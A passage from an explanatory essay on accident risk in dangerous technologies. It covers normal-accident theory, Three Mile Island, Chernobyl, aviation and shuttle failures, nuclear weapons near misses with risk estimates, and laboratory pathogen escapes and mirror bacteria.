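Four of those who answered zero argued that if decay could be triggered, it would already have happened, for instance in the extreme heat of the early universe. This is the same as the cosmic-ray argument and is subject to the same selection effect, because physicists could not exist in a universe where decay had already happened. Those who answered 90% or more argued that a sufficiently advanced civilization could do anything the laws of physics allow.

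Stone and colleagues stress that the results do not have "any bearing on the safety of existing or planned physics facilities". Some physicists had refused to take part because they feared journalists would suggest otherwise, and the same fear may have led some respondents to give lower figures. Respondents had in mind technologies such as artificial black holes and a particle accelerator as large as the Sun. Those who thought decay possible generally expected it to be very hard to trigger, even for a civilization with the resources of a galaxy.

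## Operator error and the record of nuclear near misses

Whether a collider could destroy the Earth depends mainly on whether physicists have understood nature. Everybody knows what nuclear weapons can do, and the danger is that somebody will use them by mistake. People have to store, move, repair and guard thousands of warheads every day, so the danger is a state risk, meaning it lasts as long as the weapons do. Much of the research on whether people can run such a system for generations comes from other dangerous workplaces, such as power stations, aircraft carriers and the American space programme.

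### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

In March 1979 a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, the sociologist Charles Perrow (1981) argued that better training or equipment could not have ruled out such an accident. He blamed the plant's interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads quickly, so operators have little time to work out what is happening.

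Perrow thought that nuclear plants were both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part easily spreads to others, and that small failures in them would sooner or later combine into a serious accident. He called this a "normal accident" or "system accident". He meant "normal" in the sense that the accident follows from how the system works, even if it happens rarely. A dam, by contrast, is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university is complex, but trouble in one department rarely stops the others from working.

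Engineers cannot plan for every combination of failures, partly because there are so many. Staff at Three Mile Island testified that the plant had one or two thousand valves, and that one or two would sometimes be in the wrong position for no good reason. Designers can consider what happens if any one of a thousand valves fails, but there are about 500,000 ways for two of them to fail together and 166 million ways for three. Nearly all of these combinations would do no harm, but nobody can check them all to find the few that would.

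Adding a safeguard also adds a part that can fail. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, use this example and agree with Perrow that backups can cause accidents. But they think he was too pessimistic, because backups were the only engineering remedy he considered. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material, remove unnecessary connections between parts, or shape plugs so that nobody can join the wrong wires, and these changes often make a system simpler.

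### Three Mile Island

The accident began at about four in the morning, when pumps outside the nuclear part of the plant stopped supplying water to the steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor. According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, the reactor shut down automatically, but pressure in its cooling system rose. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open.

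A control room light at Three Mile Island showed that the power used to open a valve was off, and the operators assumed that the valve had closed. But it stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, and more than a third of the cooling water escaped in the first 100 minutes.

No instrument measured the water level in the reactor itself. The operators relied on the level in a connected tank, which was rising even as the reactor lost water. They had learned never to let that tank fill completely, because this could damage the plant, so they cut back the emergency water supply. The core overheated and partly melted.

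There had been warnings. Valves of this kind had failed at least 11 times at other plants. In 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cut back the emergency water in almost the same situation, but their reactor was running at only 9% of capacity and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, recommended warning other plants. The company took more than a year to do so, partly because some of its experts feared that leaving the water on would overfill the cooling system.

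The company sent out the warning after Three Mile Island. A few months later, operators at another plant followed the new instructions and found them dangerous, and the company went back to something close to the old ones. This is good evidence for Perrow's view that many operator errors become errors only in retrospect. The operators had to decide about the water before they could know what kind of accident it was.

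The evidence that large accidents are inevitable is weaker. Perrow counted at least sixteen earlier serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants and expected about sixteen more within five years. It is hard to say whether he was right, because he included near accidents, but Three Mile Island is still the most serious accident at an American commercial nuclear plant. The NRC credits changes made afterwards, including better control-room instruments, new training and at least two resident inspectors at every site. The accident did little physical harm. The average radiation dose to the roughly 2 million people nearby was about a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

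### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were running a safety test to see whether a turbine could keep powering the cooling pumps as it slowed down. The reactor was running at low power, and the operators had withdrawn most of its control rods, which absorb neutrons and so slow the nuclear reaction. When they tried to shut the reactor down by inserting the rods, the power surged and destroyed the reactor.

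The rods had a design flaw. Each had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. Inserting a fully withdrawn rod first pushed this graphite into the lower part of the core, displacing water. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the reaction there briefly sped up. The rods also moved slowly, taking 18 seconds to go all the way in.

Engineers had discovered this effect at a similar reactor in Lithuania in 1983. According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the chief designer told the other plants about it and said he would change the design, but he did not. Many people in the industry apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

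The operators made mistakes too. They left fewer rods in the core than the rules required. But they thought this rule was only meant to help them spread power evenly through the core, and did not know that breaking it made the reactor unstable. The computer that calculated whether they were within the limit was about 50 metres from the controls and took 10 to 15 minutes to give a result.

In 1986 the same IAEA advisers had put most of the blame on the operators. By 1993 they had concluded that the faulty design mattered more. They had accused the operators of breaking a ban on running the reactor for long at low power, but that ban turned out not to exist. The operators had also disconnected the emergency cooling system for about 11 hours. The advisers still regard this as a sign of a poor attitude to safety, though they do not think it affected the accident.

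Chernobyl does not fit Perrow's theory perfectly, because somebody had found the flaw three years earlier. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is typical, and that people knew about the hazards before Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and other famous disasters but failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. If this is right, better institutions could prevent many accidents that seem inevitable. However, investigators can nearly always find a warning after a disaster, and Perrow pointed out that the staff of a complex plant receive far more warnings than they can act on.

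### Organizations that seldom fail

Other researchers, including the political scientists Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, studied organizations that do dangerous work but have surprisingly few serious accidents. These included American air traffic control, two aircraft carriers and the operators of an electricity grid. The researchers called them high-reliability organizations.

On an aircraft carrier, planes take off and land close together on a small deck crowded with people, fuel and weapons. The crew normally follows rank, but when things get busy, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. In one well-known case, a sailor reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. Officers sent the airborne planes to bases on land while the crew searched, and commended the sailor the next day. In air traffic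 control, when one controller has too many aircraft to handle, colleagues gather round and look for conflicts that the controller might miss.

La Porte and his colleagues thought these organizations succeeded because leaders cared about safety as much as performance, staff followed strict rules but could use their own judgment, everyone learned from accidents and near misses, and there were plenty of backups.

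Dulac and colleagues doubt that these habits would be enough in the systems that worried Perrow. They argue that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers kept it loosely coupled. Controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can also delay flights in bad weather, but it is harder to put safety first in combat. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people.

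Even the definition of high reliability is questionable. One researcher proposed calling an organization highly reliable if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any dangerous organization would pass this test, because a catastrophe might be possible every second of the day. They add that aircraft carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate.

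La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". People can know that much about aircraft procedures that have changed little in decades, but not about a new technology. Their work is good evidence that careful people can run a familiar system well when they have time to stop and think. But officers in a missile-warning centre may have only minutes, and nobody has ever seen the attack they are preparing for.

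### What aviation learned from crashes

Commercial aviation shows how safe a dangerous activity can become. Airlines had one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to Willie Walsh, the head of the airline trade association IATA (Transportation Today, *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024*). In 38.7 million flights in 2025, airlines had 51 accidents, eight of them fatal (IATA, 2026).

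Much of this safety came from studying crashes. In the 1970s the cargo doors of DC-10 airliners blew open in flight three times. Perrow notes that engineers had warned repeatedly of the danger, but that there were strong economic reasons to keep flying until the third failure, near Paris, killed everyone aboard. More recently, Boeing added a new control system to its 737 MAX and persuaded regulators that it was safe because a military aircraft already used a similar one. Kroll and colleagues say that Boeing failed to tell pilots about important differences. After two crashes killed 346 people, regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide.

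Kroll and colleagues quote the aviation saying "checklists are written in blood". Crashes are so useful for learning that IATA complains about late accident investigations, which it says hold back safety improvements, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

Airlines also learn from mistakes that hurt nobody. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own errors confidentially to a programme run by NASA. But the industry has also had fatal accidents to study, about six a year over the last five years, and nobody knows how safe flying would be if engineers had only the error reports to learn from. People running a system whose first serious accident could end civilization would have to match aviation's record by learning from near misses alone.

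### How people get used to warnings

The American space shuttle shows why that is difficult. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in its booster rockets. On several flights, hot gas damaged the O-rings, but the shuttle came home safely. Engineers studied the damage each time and tried to fix the problem. In January 1986, on an unusually cold morning, an O-ring seal failed and the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart, killing all seven people aboard.

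The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process that led to the accident the "normalization of deviance". After each flight, engineers compared the damage with what they had accepted before, so their standard gradually fell without anyone deciding to lower it. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that the warnings were also confusing, because a flight with damage might be followed by one with little or none, which seemed to confirm that a repair had worked. Eventually the damage was so familiar that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as expected.

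Vaughan found that nobody had hidden the problem. Everyone at NASA who needed to know about it did, but senior managers and safety staff relied on the analysis of engineers who had already accepted it. NASA reorganized after the disaster, but its safety offices still got their money from the programmes they were supposed to check. In 2003 it lost the shuttle *Columbia* in much the same way, after years in which insulating foam had broken off during launches and seemed to do no serious harm.

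Before the *Challenger* disaster, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle. Even if the chance of losing a shuttle had been 12% per flight, there would still have been about a 5% chance of 24 safe flights. So 24 safe flights were not enough to show that the shuttle was anywhere near as safe as an airliner.

### Nuclear weapons as a test case

The political scientist Scott Sagan used American nuclear weapons to test the two theories. The organization that ran them should have been the most likely to avoid accidents, because its leaders had enormous budgets and highly disciplined staff, and they knew that a mistake might kill them too. But in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan reported a long list of close calls that he had found in formerly secret archives.

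Several near misses happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, which he mistook for an intruder, and raised the alarm. At a nearby base in Wisconsin, a faulty alarm signalled that war might have begun. Pilots ran to their aircraft, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Two days later, an American spy plane on a routine mission strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. The day after that, radar operators reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. They had spotted a satellite just as somebody was running a test tape that simulated an attack.

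Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells another of Sagan's cases. An Atlas missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was ready for a test flight when the crisis began. The test went ahead on schedule, although crews were fitting other missiles at the base with nuclear warheads and Soviet observers might have mistaken the launch for the start of an attack.

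Sagan concluded that common sense, Soviet restraint and luck had done more to prevent disaster than the safety system. But around the time of the crisis, American bombers flew about 20 million miles on alert without a reported accident, as La Porte and Consolini's theory would predict.

Extra checks did not always help. *On the Brink*, Sagan's 2013 review in The American Scholar, describes how crews in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber in August 2007. Several people should have checked the missiles, but each assumed somebody else would. The pilots flew them to Louisiana without knowing what they were carrying, and the aircraft stood at the two bases for more than 24 hours in total without the usual armed guards. Because the checks were not independent, adding more gave much less protection than it seemed to.

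### Goldsboro, 1961

On the night of 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs began to leak fuel and broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the eight crew died. Each bomb had a yield of nearly 4 megatons, roughly 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

As the aircraft broke up, it released the bombs much as a crew would have done in an attack. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through most of the steps needed to arm it. When it hit the ground, its sensors sent the signal to fire, but it did not explode because a switch that the crew controlled from the cockpit was still set to "safe". The second bomb's parachute failed, and the bomb smashed into a muddy field. Investigators found its switch in the "armed" position, but the impact had damaged the switch, and other steps needed for an explosion had not taken place.

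In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe, and that an electrical fault as the bomber broke up could easily have bypassed it. Many historians accept that the accident came very close to a nuclear explosion. The switch was designed to prevent this kind of accident, so in one sense the safeguard worked. But it is worrying that so much depended on one safeguard, and engineers knew of other incidents in which switches of this kind had moved to "armed" by mistake.

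An explosion would have killed a great many people and spread fallout far beyond North Carolina. It could have become a world catastrophe only if American leaders had mistaken it for an attack.

Later accidents led to safer weapons. In September 1980 a repairman at a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a socket from a wrench. The socket fell about 70 feet and pierced the missile, and the leaking fuel later exploded. The blast threw a 9-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not go off. Sagan reports that this and other accidents persuaded the Air Force to adopt solid rocket fuel, explosives that are harder to set off by accident, and devices that disable a warhead in a fire or a fall.

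### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979 computers at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Somebody had loaded a simulation meant for training and testing onto a computer connected to the live warning system. Missile crews went on higher alert and fighters took off. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board.

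Officers checked directly with the satellites and radars, which had detected no missiles, and called off the alert after about six minutes. Because this independent check worked quickly, the incident did not come close to war, according to most accounts. The Air Force later built a separate centre for testing software, but a faulty computer chip caused more false alarms in June 1980. Marshall Shulman, an adviser at the State Department, had already written after the 1979 incident that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him, a worry much like Vaughan's about the shuttle.

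On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning satellite reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. It had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for rocket flames. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm because he knew the satellite system was new and thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radars could not yet have seen missiles at that distance, so he had no independent evidence when he decided.

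Historians disagree about how close this came to war. Petrov is often credited with saving the world, but Pavel Podvig, an expert on Soviet nuclear forces, is more sceptical, because Petrov could not order a launch and his superiors would probably have waited for the radars to confirm an attack. But relations with the United States were unusually bad that autumn, and nobody can know what Soviet leaders would have done in the few minutes available if Petrov had reported that the missiles were real.

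### What 81 years without nuclear war can prove

The world has gone 81 years without a nuclear war. By the 3/n rule of thumb, where n is the number of years without an event, this record rules out only yearly risks above about 3.7%. The rule comes from rejecting any yearly risk r that would make the observed record less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − r)^n = 0.05 gives r ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

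The table shows how much longer the record would have to be to rule out smaller risks.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Years without war needed to rule this risk out | Chance of no nuclear war in the next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 5% | 81 | 2% |
| 1% | 44% | 300 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 3,000 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 30,000 | 99% |

The record is consistent with all four risks, though only barely with the first. Evidence accumulates much faster in aviation. To show that the chance of a fatal accident per flight is below one in 5.6 million, airlines would need about 17 million flights in a row without one, which is about five months of world traffic.

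The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year, which it certainly has not been. It was probably much higher in October 1962 than in most years since. The collider argument has the further problem that a catastrophe would leave no one to record it. That is less of a problem here, because even a very large nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

### Estimates of the yearly risk

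Because the absence of nuclear war so far proves so little, researchers have tried to estimate the risk from the steps that could lead to war. In 2008 the cryptographer Martin Hellman estimated the yearly risk from only one path, a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis getting out of control, at between 0.02% and 0.5%. President Kennedy is said to have put the chance of war in 1962 at between one in three and even. If he was right, and that was the only dangerous moment since 1945, the average risk has been about 0.4% to 0.6% a year.

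In 2013 Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler modelled accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia by combining the frequency of false alarms with the chance that leaders would believe one and launch. Their highest plausible estimate of the risk was more than a hundred times their lowest, mainly because nobody knows how leaders would react. The superforecasters gave a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, which is about 0.05% a year.

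These figures do not all measure the same thing. Hellman and the superforecasters included wars that leaders might start deliberately, and the superforecasters counted only extremely deadly ones. But even a 0.05% chance each year would mean about a 40% chance of such a catastrophe within a thousand years.

### Do near misses show danger or safety?

One side in this dispute sees a near miss as proof that disaster almost happened. The other sees it as proof that the safeguards worked. A simple calculation helps to show what they disagree about:

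yearly risk = near misses per year × chance that a near miss leads to war

Suppose there have been ten serious near misses in 81 years, or about one every eight years. Surviving all ten rules out only that each had more than about a 26% chance of leading to war. If the chance was 10%, the average yearly risk was about 1.2%, and if it was 0.1%, about 0.012%. To estimate the yearly risk, we therefore need to know how many independent safeguards were left each time, as well as how many near misses there were.

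It is more reassuring when a planned safeguard stops an accident than when an individual happens to make a good decision, because the next person on duty might decide differently. The cases differ a great deal in this respect. In 1979 working sensors quickly contradicted the false alarm, and officers had been trained to check them. At Goldsboro only one switch was left to prevent a nuclear detonation. In 1983 the decisive step was one officer's guess, though there may have been further checks above him.

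The published cases are probably incomplete too. In one list of ten, six involve only the United States, three involve only the Soviet Union or Russia, and the tenth is the Cuban missile crisis. None comes from China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Those countries have had far fewer weapons, but they also publish less about their mistakes. But engineers and officers have fixed many of the faults behind the older cases, so the past rate may overstate the danger today.

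New equipment could raise or lower the risk. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a missile shield, later named Golden Dome, which is to include more satellites for tracking missiles. If these satellites are independent of the older ones, officers will recognize a false alarm more easily. But a shield has to respond within minutes, so it could couple sensors and weapons more tightly, which is what Perrow warned about.

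Perrow thought some systems were too dangerous to keep. After the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan, he wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that such systems "cannot be made safe, regardless of human effort". Short of abolishing nuclear weapons, governments could make them less tightly coupled by taking missiles off high alert. Sagan argued in 2013 that no sensible policy required the United States to keep more than a thousand weapons ready to launch at short notice. If a launch took days to prepare, a six-minute false alarm could hardly start a war. Opponents reply that in a crisis both sides might race to ready their missiles again, and each might be tempted to strike before the other had finished.

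## Laboratory accidents with pathogens

A contagious virus copies itself, so even a small laboratory accident can cause great harm, whereas a nuclear weapon that explodes by accident releases only the energy it was designed to release. If every infected person infects two more, a single case leads to about a thousand new cases in the tenth round of infection and about a million in the twentieth. With five days between rounds, it takes a little over three months to reach the twentieth.

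In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, but the evidence for an escape is very strong. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Two years later, Matthew Meselson and his colleagues reported that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and that farm animals had died farther along the same line. They thought that less than a gram of spores had escaped. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, wrote that one shift had removed a clogged filter and the next had started work without replacing it, though he had heard this second-hand. Anthrax almost never spreads from person to person, and the victims did not infect anyone else, so the deaths were limited to people who had breathed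 in the spores.

### Smallpox, SARS and influenza

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England, fell ill with smallpox, ten months after the world's last natural case. She worked above a laboratory that was studying the virus. She died in September. Her mother caught the disease but survived. Parker's virus matched a strain from the laboratory, which was almost certainly the source, but nobody ever proved how the virus reached her. A government inquiry thought it had most likely travelled through an air duct, but a court acquitted the university of breaking safety law. Vaccination and quarantine stopped the outbreak at two cases. Other countries later destroyed or handed over their smallpox stocks, and only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, now officially hold the virus.

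The respiratory disease SARS killed 774 people in the natural outbreak of 2002 and 2003. The virus then escaped from laboratories six times, according to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*: once in Singapore, once in Taiwan and four times from a single laboratory in China. The first two escapes happened in late 2003 and the Chinese ones in early 2004. The Taiwanese laboratory worked at biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), the strictest of four levels of precaution. In China the virus infected seven people outside the laboratory, and one of them, a researcher's mother, died. Health officials contained every escape, which was easier because people with SARS rarely infected others before they were obviously ill. Six escapes without a pandemic are weak reassurance, since that outcome would not be very surprising even if each escape had a one-in-three chance of starting one.

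The most serious and most disputed case involves influenza. In 1977 a type of flu that had disappeared twenty years earlier broke out in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. A common estimate is that it killed 700,000 people. Flu viruses change constantly as they spread, but this one was almost identical to strains from about 1950, so somebody had probably kept it in a freezer. It might have escaped from a laboratory. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall argued in 2015 that a vaccine trial was more likely, perhaps one using live virus that researchers hadn't weakened enough. Either way the pandemic would have been an accident of research, but no document or witness has confirmed either explanation.

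An advisory group to the World Health Organization reported in June 2025 that most available evidence suggested the virus that causes COVID-19 came from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident without data that China had not shared. The White House blames a laboratory in Wuhan, and the CIA considers a laboratory origin more likely, though with low confidence. The Chinese government rejects that explanation.

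In 2017 Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 on the risk of a biological catastrophe. According to UnHerd, Rees would win if "a bioterror or bioerror" caused a million casualties in a single event, within six months starting no later than the end of 2020. Ostertag, in *All We Have Is Each Other*, quotes Rees's definition of bioerror as something that has the effect of a terrorist attack but "rises from inadvertence rather than evil intent". COVID-19 easily caused a million casualties in time, so the result depends on the pandemic's origin. In June 2021 the two men discussed in the *New Statesman* whether they could name a winner (Rees, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, 2021). The evidence did not settle the bet then and still does not. Even if Rees was right, the accident was a long way from ending humanity. The WHO estimates about 15 million deaths in the first two years, roughly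 0.2% of the world's population.

### What the counts leave out

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often accidents happen. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study that found 309 reports of infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, involving 51 pathogens. Eight were fatal, and staff had made procedural mistakes in 69.3% of the 309. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* lists 71 incidents, some of them deliberate. It leaves out hospital infections and focuses on especially dangerous pathogens.

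Lists of laboratory accidents are incomplete because they depend on people to report and publish their own mistakes. Some workers may never know that they were infected at work. Even when they do, the cause often remains uncertain, as *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* points out. Governments may also hide an accident, as the Soviet Union did for thirteen years.

Canadian laboratories have had to report incidents to a national system since 2015, so their records give an idea of how many infections are missing from the worldwide count. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine infections in six years, or 1.5 a year. The worldwide study found about 14 a year. Canada has about 0.5% of the world's people and is unlikely to have a tenth of its laboratory infections, so the worldwide figure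 probably leaves out most of them. Most of the infected people in Canada were highly educated and had worked with pathogens for years, so inexperience was not the main problem there.

Better reporting would reveal more infections, but the share that kill is probably lower than the published figure, because deaths are harder to overlook than mild illness. Six of the nine Canadian cases involved *Salmonella* or *E. coli*, which are unlikely to start a pandemic from a laboratory. The most important missing figure for pandemic risk is the number of contagious infections that nobody notices before the worker goes home.

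### The mousepox experiment

An experiment can also go wrong when everybody follows the rules. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had altered mousepox, a relative of smallpox that doesn't infect people, to try to make a contraceptive for mice. Instead, the altered virus killed mice from a breed that normally survives mousepox, and about half of the vaccinated mice.

Researchers choose their precautions according to how dangerous they expect a virus to be. If it turns out to be far more dangerous, they may discover this while handling it with precautions meant for something milder. In this case the virus was harmless to people, but other researchers realized from the result that a similar change might make a human virus deadlier and able to overcome a vaccine.

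Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs replied in the same year, in *Creation of Killer Poxvirus Could Have Been Predicted*, that earlier research had given reason to expect the result. If so, the mistake resembles the one at Castle Bravo, where the designers left out a reaction they could have considered. Reviewers from neighbouring fields might catch such a mistake, but they would not catch a danger that no field yet understands.

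### Estimating the chance of a pandemic

To estimate the risk from research on a dangerous virus, researchers usually multiply four numbers:

chance of a pandemic ≈ chance of escape per laboratory-year × chance that an escape spreads worldwide × number of laboratories × number of years

A laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year. The formula is accurate only when the answer is small, for the same reason that summing the yearly risks overstates the total risk.

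The best-known estimate of the risk of a laboratory-caused pandemic comes from the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby. In 2014, after experiments had made bird flu spread between ferrets through the air, they called for a halt to research that might create new pandemic viruses. They found four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years at American BSL-3 laboratories, or 0.2% per laboratory-year, and assumed that an infection with one of the new viruses would have a 5% to 60% chance of spreading worldwide. The risk of a pandemic was therefore about 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. For ten laboratories working for ten years, that means an 18% chance of at least one infection and a 1% to 10% chance of a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied the risk by the number of deaths a severe flu pandemic might cause to get an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million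 deaths per laboratory-year.

Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret studies in Rotterdam, objected that figures for all BSL-3 laboratories did not apply to his own. His staff wore respirators and had flu vaccinations, and could take antiviral drugs and go into quarantine after an accident. He lowered his estimate of the risk for each precaution and concluded that an accident in his laboratory would lead to wider spread less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that he lacked the data to support such large reductions.

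The two sides' figures for a single laboratory differ by a factor of more than a million, mostly because Fouchier multiplied together the reductions in risk from each precaution. That is right only if the precautions fail independently. But a worker who doesn't notice an exposure won't take the drugs or go into quarantine, so one mistake can defeat several precautions. Fouchier's whole argument could also be flawed. If there were a 1% chance of that, and the risk in that case were at the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, the total risk would be one in a million a year, about 30,000 times his figure.

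However, the 0.2% figure comes from only four infections, so chance could have made it several times too high or too low. Most of the pathogens were also not flu viruses. Other records give similar rates but don't remove that problem. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) reports 40 exposures and two suspected infections in a year, at 3.8 exposures per 100 licences. About 0.2% of licences therefore had a suspected infection, though a licence is not the same as a laboratory.

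The risk of a laboratory accident can look smaller or larger depending on how it is counted. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (2013) gives figures for American laboratories, which reported 639 possible releases of dangerous pathogens from 2004 to 2010. Only 11 led to infections, and nobody died or infected anyone else. With 10,639 approved workers, that is about one infection per 6,800 workers per year. At that rate, a laboratory with 14 such workers would have a risk of about 0.2% a year, while the risk for a project with two workers would be much lower.

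The chance that an escape spreads is just as uncertain. If an infected person infects two others on average, and everyone is equally likely to pass the virus on, a single case has about an 80% chance of starting a large outbreak when nobody intervenes. If the average is the same but a few people cause most infections, the chance can fall to about 11%, because the first case will probably infect nobody. Quick action lowers the chance further. In the 2013 paper's simulations of an escaped flu virus, officials could reliably contain an outbreak only if each case infected no more than about 1.5 others. There was also a 5% to 15% chance that nobody would detect the escape at all.

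Past pandemics provide a rough check on these calculations. If research caused the 1977 pandemic and no other since 1945, the average worldwide rate is about 1.2% a year. If it also caused COVID-19, the rate is 2.5%. If it caused neither, the record rules out only rates above about 3.7%. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate includes attacks as well as accidents, as do the forecasts Clancy used to weigh the benefits of science against its dangers.

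Estimates of the risk differ by orders of magnitude partly because one covers a single careful laboratory, another an average one, and others the whole world. The worldwide risk can rise even if each laboratory becomes safer, because the number of laboratories is growing. The 2013 paper counted 38 BSL-4 laboratories worldwide, and a 2023 survey by the Global BioLabs project counted 51 in operation, with 18 more under construction or planned.

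None of these figures is the chance of human extinction, which would require a pandemic to get past quarantine, immunity and isolation almost everywhere. Those defences might not be enough against mirror bacteria.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses one form for its DNA and one for its proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and natural bacteria could not evolve into one, because too many molecules would have to change at once.

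Some of the people now trying to prevent mirror life once wanted to create it. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, reports that about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia in 2019 to suggest bold projects to the US National Science Foundation. Mirror bacteria were among their favourites, partly because they might produce drugs that the immune system would not attack. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended, recalled that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists were there.

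Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began looking into the dangers of mirror life at about the same time. In 2022 he described his worries to the microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman then asked ecologists and immunologists with the same hope, but none of them could reassure him. A larger group spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to prove that the danger was not real. The group included Kate Adamala, who had shared the first American grant for exploring mirror life. She, Glass and others came to believe that nobody should make mirror life.

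In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues discuss mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Immune systems recognize many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might all fail to fight a mirror infection. The viruses and many of the predators that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack mirror bacteria either. The 38 scientists could not rule out deadly infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". They said that most of them had been sceptical at first and that their analysis was uncertain.

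They also considered making mirror bacteria that could live only in a laboratory. Evolution or human error could defeat that safeguard, and somebody else could remove it fairly easily. Medicines and resistant crops might protect some people, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean. An isolated village would probably escape an ordinary pandemic, but mirror bacteria might still get into its soil and water.

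Other scientists doubt parts of this argument:

- The molecular biologist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science and fears that a broad ban would stop useful medical research.
- The immune system can recognize some mirror molecules. Anthrax bacteria can have a coat made of mirror-image amino acids, and *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* describes a vaccine that produced antibodies against it. The paper adds that another important part of the immune response would probably fail.
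- Natural bacteria might win the competition for food. *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, a 2026 modelling study, concludes that lack of suitable nutrients and competition would limit mirror bacteria in a wide range of conditions.

The modelling result is most reassuring for places where bacteria are short of food. Where predators and viruses keep natural bacteria scarce, a mirror bacterium that escaped both could have a large advantage even if it fed poorly. Adamala and colleagues also note that some common bacteria can live on nutrients that have no mirror form. Experiments on single mirror molecules could settle some of these disputes, but directly testing how a mirror bacterium would behave would require making one.

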